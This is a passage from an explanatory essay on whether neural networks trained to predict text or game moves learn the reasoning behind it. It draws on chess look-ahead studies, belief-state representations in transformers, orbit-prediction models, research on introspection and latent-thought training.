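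One of the network's failures comes directly from learning Stockfish's verdicts without the reasoning behind them. Every forced win Stockfish found counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the network couldn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It also had no record of its previous move, so it could switch from one winning plan to another and sometimes draw or even lose a won game. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation matched, so the playing program did use some search to finish won games. The network also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, but only because its input left out the earlier moves.

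### Look-ahead inside the network

"Without search" means that the program around the network doesn't search. The layers might still do something like a search within one forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a 15-layer Leela network about as strong as the one Ruoss and colleagues trained. Leela's developers had trained it to predict the results of searches by an earlier version. The network handles each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so researchers can examine the activity on one square at a time.

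They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on the square where the third move will land. To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activity, one square at a time, into the run on the original position. At one middle layer, copying the activity on the third move's square would typically reduce a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. Copying it on the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares would reduce that probability only to about 37%.

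Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one of about 1.5 million numbers there to zero could bring a 50% probability down to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters. The interventions and the probe agree, which is good evidence that the network uses information about its future moves. However, the researchers had picked positions where look-ahead was likely, followed only one line of play in each, and could not describe the full algorithm.

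Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar signs for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh. When two first moves were about equally good, disrupting the later part of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other move, as would happen with a player comparing the two. But some parts of the network responded mostly to particular patterns of squares, or mostly when checkmate was near, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

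Look-ahead does not always decide the move, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while the solutions usually involved a sacrifice. When they altered the network's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

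Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on the same puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its weight to the right move. The network would therefore have had a lower loss on them if its output had followed its own look-ahead. These positions had probably never come up in training, and a preference for safety works well in most games.

A newer Leela network can choose moves very differently from a search. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position where White can checkmate immediately, which a search looking one move ahead would find. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this preference to parts of the network that gave too much weight to a defensive consideration.

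### Difficulty and method

A network that had learned Stockfish's procedure should also play well from unusual starting positions, because the search works the same way from any position. Mészáros and colleagues tested this with a network they had trained to name Stockfish's best move. It was a much weaker player than the one Ruoss and colleagues built. In ordinary chess it finished above three deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, over 99% of its moves were legal, but it finished above only one of the three. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. Its knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to new games, but much of its skill at choosing among moves did not. On Lichess, its Chess960 rating was no lower than its ordinary one, but most of its opponents there presumably also know ordinary openings best.

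Predicting a searcher is also a different goal from playing well without search. An engine may be right to make a sacrifice that wins only if every later move is exact, but the same sacrifice may be a mistake for a network that won't find those moves. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on the results of games it played against itself without search. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength held steady or rose slightly. Further training on puzzles alone raised its puzzle score more but lowered its playing rating by about 260 points.

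From the difficulty of perfect prediction, we can therefore infer that training need not stop at the level of the people or programs that produced the data, but we can infer very little about how a model that is far from perfect makes its predictions. The score a model reaches is more informative. A high score on new chess positions rules out a table of stored answers, but we can't tell from it whether the strongest chess networks search, apply rules of thumb or do some of each.

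Limited resources can also make a predictor learn something other than the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, where a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computation could predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly. A limited one does better by learning which shapes tend to form, how they move and what happens when they collide, none of which appears in the rules. For the pupil's faulty subtraction, copying the process takes the least computation. In the Leela networks, training produced some look-ahead and a preference for safe moves that can override it. Researchers learned this by intervening on the networks, because the difficulty of chess would have been consistent with either method.

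## Can different processes give the same predictions?

If two ways of thinking lead people to write the same things equally often, no amount of their text can tell the two apart. This follows from how the probability of a text depends on its causes. Write X for a text and Z for the hidden thinking behind it. Then

p(X) = Σ_Z p(Z) p(X | Z)

The sum runs over every line of thinking Z that could have led to the text X. Here p(Z) is how common that thinking is, and p(X | Z) is the probability that someone thinking that way would write X. A model has the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match p(X), and many combinations of p(Z) and p(X | Z) can add up to the same p(X).

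Suppose pupils at two schools answer 17 + 25 with 42 nine times out of ten and with 32 the rest of the time. At one school, every pupil knows how to carry but forgets to in one sum out of ten. At the other, nine pupils out of ten always carry and the tenth never does. A model trained on single sums from either school would learn the same probabilities.

Longer texts can distinguish these schools. If each pupil does two such sums on a page, both answers are wrong on about 1% of pages at the school of forgetful pupils and on 10% at the other. But text of any length would fail to distinguish Ana from Ben if neither made mistakes or showed any working. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which explanation is true. Anyone who trains a model on thoughts inferred from text also has to choose among explanations that fit the same text.

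A model's probabilities leave its own workings open in the same way.

### Block's machine

An extreme example is the imaginary machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which can hold a conversation but does not think. Block, a philosopher, used it to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine's programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on.

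Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had already thought of every joke it makes. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He would still call Martians intelligent if their minds worked quite differently from people's, and ruled out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

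Block also considered the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair reply to a definition, but it doesn't support the view that a real network might work this way.

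Even sums soon become too numerous to store in a table as the numbers get longer. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, but about 8 × 10^19 sums of two ten-digit numbers. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. A table with just one bit per sum would need about 12 million times as much space. So if a model of that size reliably gets randomly chosen ten-digit sums right, it must be using some regularity that many sums share, rather than looking up whole sums.

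However, there may be several compact ways to use such regularities. Adding by carrying requires only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for the carry. Rounding is also a short procedure, and networks trained on the same arithmetic task have learned different algorithms. Block suggested that a machine that only has to do as well as most people could combine a small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which picked out key words such as "father" and replied with stock questions. Such a collection of shortcuts is a much more realistic alternative to reasoning than a complete table. But Block expected these tricks only to postpone the explosion in size, so a long or varied enough test should expose them.

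Block's other example was a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. This machine needs no table, but Block thought it was unintelligent too. Yet if it simulated Ana's particles, it would pass the interchange test for her procedure, because changing the simulated brain activity that holds her carry would change the answer from 42 to 32. So a machine could contain a person's reasoning, in the sense that matters here, even if Block was right that it was unintelligent.

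### What optimal prediction requires

A good predictor need not copy the process that produced the text, but it does have to keep track of which state that process might be in. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1). A program generating the sequence only needs to know which step comes next, but an observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work that out from the symbols.

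Suppose the observer first sees a 1. All three steps were equally likely beforehand. The fixed 0 could not have produced a 1, the fixed 1 was certain to, and the coin would have done so half the time. The observer should therefore give a probability of 2/3 to "this was the fixed 1" and 1/3 to "this was the coin". After the fixed 1 comes the coin, and after the coin comes the fixed 0, so the probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is

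2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

If another 1 appears, the earlier one must have been the fixed 1 and this one the coin flip. The next symbol must then be 0, and the observer will know the position in the cycle from then on.

The observer's probabilities over the hidden steps are called a belief state. For any source with hidden states, the rule for updating it after seeing a symbol x is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, x, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) T(i, x, k)

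Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and T(i, x, j) is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the repeating source, the rule gives these results:

| Seen so far | Probability that the next step is the fixed 0 / fixed 1 / coin | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Probability that the one after is 1 |
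|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In three of these rows, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the symbol after that all differ. A predictor that remembered only its probabilities for the next symbol would lose information it needs one step later.

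Suppose an unsigned page of sums includes 17 + 25 = 45. The writer probably rounds numbers before adding, here from 17 to 20, and sometimes forgets to correct for it afterwards. A good predictor would then give more probability to 53 as the answer to 18 + 33. To do this, the predictor has to infer from the page what kind of writer produced it, an inference the writer doesn't need to make to write the page.

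An optimal predictor must distinguish two histories whenever they imply different probabilities for any later text, but it doesn't need to discover the true hidden states. As Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many different sources of this kind can produce the same sequence with the same probabilities. If Ana and Ben would always go on to write the same things, the predictor can treat them as one writer.

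### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of network used for language models, represent these beliefs. To be able to calculate the correct belief state after every sequence, they trained small transformers on the output of artificial sources.

One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces three symbols. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression, a simple kind of probe, to look for these points in the network's activity, a set of 64 numbers at each position. They found a two-dimensional slice of the activity that closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and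 it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the fractal regardless of the data.

Another source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The network was trained only to predict the next bit, but it also learned to keep information for later predictions. Distances between its representations matched distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. If the network had kept only what it needed for the next bit, its activity would have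 been similar in all the states that give the same next-bit probabilities.

These results show that the networks' activity contains the beliefs, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks update them by anything like the rule above. They also mention a transformer with parameters set by hand that predicts the three-bit source perfectly, even though a linear regression cannot read the beliefs off its activity. So perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this form of representation, even if training tends to produce it.

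Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer forms its beliefs about Mess3. The ideal rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, starting each update from the result of the last. A transformer's attention handles all the earlier symbols at once. It starts from what an observer would believe before seeing any symbols and adds a separate correction for each one, with smaller corrections for symbols further back. In one of the networks, each further step back reduced a symbol's influence by 45%. These sums form a different fractal from the ideal one, and the rest of the layer turns it into a close match for the correct beliefs. The network therefore reaches nearly the same beliefs as the ideal observer through a different sequence of operations.

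The network's internal states can also be more compact than the source's. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai found that several types of network represent some sources with far fewer dimensions than a list of probabilities over ordinary hidden states would need. These representations use mathematics from quantum theory, though the networks run on ordinary computers.

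Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 10. Nothing in the data explicitly marked the five processes, but about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking lose information. Early in training, the networks still used about 10 dimensions, and they expanded beyond that later if the noise was strong. At least early on, they learned a simple approximation even though a more complicated representation would have given a lower loss.

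These experiments all used tiny artificial languages. Jerpelea (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, having the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the documents alone and tried to read the hidden direction from the new model's internal activity. The readout was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of how the text was made. The readout's R² with the ideal observer's beliefs was 0.49.

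Much of that score came from recognising which direction the recent text suggested. Another network, trained on documents where the direction could jump anywhere, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Knowing the ring helped only a little, but the gain came where it should, after the direction had changed for the first time in a document. Before that, the two networks did equally well.

Evidence from an existing language model is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features (directions in its activity) that might together represent a belief state. If a group does, the mixture of its features should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, while none of three randomly assembled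 groups did. Levinson also tried to steer the model's writing by changing its activity. A group that seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person scored highest, at 0.419, but a random group scored 0.358. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The candidates concerned grammar and style, so even a firm result would not show that the model tracks the steps of someone's argument.

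### Predicting orbits without Newton

A model might keep all the information it needs for prediction and still not use it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which let him predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by forces, using laws that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

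They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. On new systems its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in one way instead of another. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a theory that assigns each input a state. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
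2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' outputs on new inputs. If the model extrapolates according to the theory, inputs with similar states should get similar outputs, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

This probe tests whether the model relies on the state when it learns a new task, whereas an ordinary probe looks for the state inside the network. The orbit model did poorly when tested with 100 datasets of 100 examples each, often giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

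In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for formulas that fitted the model's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

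One possible objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, because the star is so much heavier. A model can therefore predict orbits well without learning m₂, the planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motion. The results were about as poor.

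They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on game records chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. However, it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Models trained to reconstruct the board often produced boards that contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. This suggests that the models extrapolate partly from which moves are legal rather than from the whole board.

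However, learning to predict did help the Othello model with a new task. In judging which colour had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The probe's datasets assign 0s and 1s to boards at random, so the probe may miss knowledge that helps with more natural tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose models of the time. They gave each model the positions from five orbits and the force at 10 of the 450 points in each orbit, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. Discussing more realistic problems in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said there seemed to be a long way to go "even for something like basic mechanics". The models' training data must have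 included Newton's law many times, so they probably failed more because they didn't recognise when to apply it than because they had never learned it.

### Kepler and Newton in one design

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The network starts with unrelated random numbers for each token, so it has to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained model's token representations only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Newton's law of gravitation depends on distance, which a model can't work out accurately if it represents positions this roughly.

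They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so the models learned to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. In their simulations, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one by Newton's method, because they give the planet's position and velocity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
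|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model given two positions seemed to calculate forces, as in Newton's method, while the model given 100 seemed to use Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to the path so far and continuing it. Both methods can predict orbits, but Kepler's gave more accurate predictions in this case, apparently because noise in any one position matters less when there are 100.

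These results come from linear probes, and the force in these simulations depends only on the planet's position, so a network could represent the force without using it to predict the next position. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Applying the inductive bias probe to both models would be a good way to test this.

### Hypotheses that text leaves open

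In the orbit experiments, the researchers knew the law behind the data because they had written the simulator. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge raised the harder case of ordinary text, which has many authors and a lot of noise. Millidge argued that a very large number of hypotheses about human psychology may fit the same text. Even a perfect reasoner would then not know which was true, and more scaling would not help, because no model can infer more from its data than a perfect reasoner could. Millidge was responding to people who hope that a model could work out human psychology from text because human thinking produced it.

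The formula for updating beliefs shows why. For two hypotheses about the thinking behind a text,

p(Z₁ | X) / p(Z₂ | X) = [p(Z₁) / p(Z₂)] × [p(X | Z₁) / p(X | Z₂)]

If both hypotheses give every text the same probability, the last ratio is always 1, so the reasoner's odds don't change, however much it reads. A trained network will still use a particular procedure, but its design and training determine which one, as the number of visible positions did for the orbit models.

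Scientists often get around this problem by doing experiments, in which they change one cause, hold other things constant and see what happens. Millidge pointed out that a model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot do this. But the text can include reports of other people's experiments, including some on how people think. Text can also separate hypotheses when it contains more than the final answer. A page of sums that includes the words "carry 1" is far more likely to be Ana's than Ben's, as long as people write down the steps they actually used.

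## Is written reasoning a record of the thinking behind it?

The words "carry 1" help a model tell Ana's page from Ben's only if Ana wrote them because she carried. She might have added another way and then written out the sum the way her teacher likes. How much a model can learn about thinking from text depends on how closely the writing follows the writer's thinking, which varies with the kind of text.

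### Proofs, worked solutions and omitted steps

A published proof follows the thinking least closely. Mathematicians write proofs to convince readers that a theorem is true, so they leave out failed attempts and often present the steps in a different order from the one in which they found them. A proof in calculus may open with "let δ = ε/3", although its author learned that 3 would work only after working through the rest. The proof can be a valid trace, in which every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, without recording how anyone found it. The 3 is hard to predict because the calculation that explains it comes later.

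The writer of a textbook solution usually knows the answer already and shows the method students should learn. A pupil's rough working is closer to the pupil's own thinking, and can even be part of it. When a pupil doing addition writes the carried 1 above the tens column so she doesn't have to remember it, she is using the page to calculate.

*Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, argues that models learn from finished work, not from the process of producing it. GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. The essay describes a Google tool trained on sequences of programmers' edits. Starting from a blank file, the tool wrote a working skeleton and then added functions to it, much as a programmer might. But a log of edits still leaves out the minutes a programmer spends thinking between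 them. Later models can do the long multiplications that GPT-4 failed in the essay, but most published text is still finished work.

Writers also skip steps that readers can easily fill in, which *ToW* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls reporting bias. In its example, Bruce Lee meets a film director at noon, the lunch lasts two hours, and he misses an event because there is no flight to Hong Kong after 2 pm. The passage leaves out the step that two hours after noon is 2 pm. A gap like this may even help a model learn the missing step, since it can predict "2 pm" better by doing the addition itself. With a longer gap, though, the model has to do more steps in one forward pass, with no correction from the text on the intermediate ones.

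### Thinking aloud

Psychologists come closest to a record of thinking when they ask people to talk while solving a problem. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when such recordings can be trusted. In their account, people can report what they are attending to, but not the processes that brought it to their attention. Someone multiplying 24 by 6 might say "six fours are 24, carry 2, six twos are 12, 14, so 144". The words are already in the speaker's mind, so saying them aloud should change little. Describing something that isn't in words, such as an imagined chess position, takes longer but should leave the order of the thoughts the same. Asking people to explain each step is riskier, because looking for reasons they wouldn't otherwise have thought about can change how they solve the problem.

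Even a good recording of someone thinking aloud has gaps. The speaker doesn't say how they know that six fours are 24, because practice has removed any steps they once used. People who describe their thinking afterwards also forget steps and make up others. The web contains few transcripts of people thinking aloud and many explanations written afterwards.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong about what influenced them. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured those further to the right. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded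 that people in this situation work out what would plausibly make someone choose a pair of stockings, rather than observing their own thinking.

Critics have disputed how far this conclusion reaches. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what introspection should be able to detect. A shopper might be right that the last pair felt softest without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Nisbett and Wilson also relied on the finding that outside observers gave much the same explanations as the people in the experiments. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that this test is confounded, because the two groups would also agree if people could see why they acted and observers guessed correctly.

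Both views can be largely right, because people in the stockings experiment were asked for the cause of a choice, while Ericsson and Simon trusted reports of the thoughts themselves. For a model, the difference matters most in reviews, political arguments and other text where people justify a decision. Predicting this text well means learning how people justify decisions, which may not be how they make them. A written sum or proof is safer to learn from, because its steps lead to the answer even if the writer reached it another way.

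### Reasoning without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people do not reason in sentences. If they did, writing could at least in principle copy their thoughts down. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Other people speak almost normally but have trouble reasoning. In healthy people, brain scans show that a network of areas in the left hemisphere responds to words and grammar during listening, reading, speaking and writing, but is largely inactive during arithmetic, logic and other reasoning tasks.

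In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logic in two men, S.A. and G.S., whose aphasia was so severe that they had trouble telling who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, the men had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and apply it to new lists. G.S. solved 39 of 40 rules and S.A. 19 of 25, about as well as people without brain damage. The men also scored well above average for their ages on a test of completing geometric patterns. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they could also communicate the rules with gestures or sketches.

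Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy adults. Reading a logic problem activates the language areas, so the researchers compared hard problems with easy ones of about the same length. The harder deductions produced no extra activity in those areas. Working out a number rule produced slightly more activity there than applying a known one, but the effect was less than a quarter the size of the response to sentences.

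The evidence from aphasia is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on a card-sorting test in which patients have to discover the current sorting rule. About 70% of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients whose main difficulty was grammar did well. Kean and colleagues argue in reply to such findings that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so one patient who reasons well without language is more informative than many who have lost both. That is a good reply, but they describe S.A. and G.S. mainly in terms of lost grammar, so the two cases are stronger evidence against reasoning in sentences than against any role for word meanings. The scans help with the question of word meanings, because the language areas respond to those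 as well.

These findings concern adults, who may have needed language to learn to reason. Some deaf children spend years with almost no access to language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and build chains of cause and effect, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects this account entirely, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves.

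If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, written reasoning is a translation of thoughts that were mostly not in words. A translation can still preserve the steps, as G.S. showed when he drew "reverse the numbers" without being able to say it. The findings therefore do not rule out that a model can learn reasoning from text, but they suggest that it has to reconstruct more than inner speech.

### Writing the missing thoughts into the text

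Researchers have tested how much the missing steps matter by having a model write them and training on the result. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed product of longer thinking. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model only p(X), the probability of a text X. With Z again standing for the thinking behind the text, they taught a model two further things:

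- p(Z, X) is the probability of the thought and the text together. A model that has learned it can think first and then write.
- q(Z | X) is the model's estimate of which thoughts are likely, given the text. A model that has learned it can read a passage and suggest what the writer was thinking.

The training works as follows:

1. A program cuts each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
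2. GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than the one in training, reads each chunk and the three before it. It writes down the background knowledge and the steps of reasoning that the chunk leaves out.
3. The program flips a coin for the position of each thought. A thought placed before its chunk trains p(Z, X), and a thought placed after it trains q(Z | X). Special markers separate thoughts from ordinary text.
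4. The model trains on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction.

The trained model can then write its own thoughts when given a problem. Asked for the larger of two consecutive squares that differ by 35, for example, it can write that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 = 35, so n is 17 and the larger square is 18² = 324.

Ruan and colleagues further trained versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics. They trained each version for 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats. They then tested the versions on competition problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K), letting all of them write out steps before answering.

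| Further training on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| the original pages, about 16 times over | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| paraphrases of the original pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| latent thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| latent thoughts paired with their own chunks | 25.4% | 33.6% |

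The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% overstates how much the thoughts help, because training on the same pages 16 times is inefficient. But training with the thoughts also worked better than training on 8 billion tokens of fresh text, which suggests that the model had been learning far less from each page than it could have.

### The stronger teacher

GPT-4o-mini knows much more mathematics than TinyLlama, so the smaller model may have learned from its teacher and not from the thinking behind the pages. The table provides a partial check, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the step-by-step paraphrases, and slightly more of them than thoughts. A stronger teacher therefore can't fully explain the 6-point difference between 19.4% and 25.4% on MATH, though it might explain most of the gain over plain text.

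Another reason for caution is that the version with unrelated chunks scored 22.4% on MATH, only 3 points below the full method, even though its thoughts explained nothing in the text around them. Much of the benefit on competition problems therefore seems to come from training on a lot of clearly written reasoning. Pairing the thoughts with the right text mattered much more on GSM8K, where it added 13 points.

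To reduce the teacher's role, Ruan and colleagues had the small model write its own thoughts. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, to teach it the task. They then worked in rounds on a separate, fixed set of 1.92 billion tokens. In each round, the current model wrote four candidate thoughts for every chunk of text, and the program picked one at random, with better thoughts more likely to be picked. They then trained a new copy of TinyLlama on the text with the chosen thoughts and used it for the next round.

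The program weights each thought by

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

where all the probabilities also depend on the earlier text. Suppose the text so far is "17 + 25 =", the next chunk is "42", and the model is still too weak to add in one go. (The numbers are invented.) One suggested thought is "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1". The model gives it a probability of 0.01 before seeing the answer, and 42 has a probability of 0.9 after it. The other suggestion is "the answer is 42". It makes 42 almost certain, at 0.99, but the model would have thought of it beforehand with a probability of only 0.001. If the model is equally likely to suggest either thought once it has seen the answer, with a probability of 0.3, the weights are

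- 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.03 for the carry
- 0.001 × 0.99 / 0.3 = 0.0033 for the bare answer

The program picks the carry about nine times out of ten. A thought scores well if it helps predict the text and the model could have produced it without knowing what came next. The text therefore helps select the thoughts, and nobody has to mark the answers.

MATH scores rose for three rounds and then levelled off. When the researchers also trained each model on example problems before testing it, scores kept rising through the fourth round. Models from the loop beat models trained on the plain text alone, even when both had the same total amount of training. Suggesting more thoughts per chunk, up to eight, also helped.

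The improvement from one round to the next is the best evidence here that text contains usable information about the thinking behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote nothing new after the start, and the text stayed the same, so only the model's own thoughts had changed. The comparison with plain text is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini had helped train the model that began the loop. These results also come from a small model, TinyLlama, and mathematical text. Large models may already work out much of what TinyLlama missed.

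Thoughts that predict the text better aren't necessarily the writer's, since carrying and rounding predict Ben's "42" equally well. The method can teach a model a sound way to get from one line to the next, which is sense (c) of learning the reasoning, without teaching it the writer's own way, which is sense (d). GPT-4o-mini's thoughts are also tidier and more consistent than a person's first attempts usually are.

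Its thoughts also have the advantage of hindsight, because it sees the chunk before explaining it. Xu and colleagues removed this advantage by having the stronger GPT-4o guess a word from the earlier text alone and explain its guess. They kept the explanation if the guess was right or close. Five models trained on 8 million tokens of text plus about 70,000 of these explanations scored 3 to 9 points higher on average across four reasoning tests than when trained on the text alone. The effect varied between models, and on GSM8K one rose from 17% to 40% while another fell from 14% to 12%.

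### Loss on ordinary text

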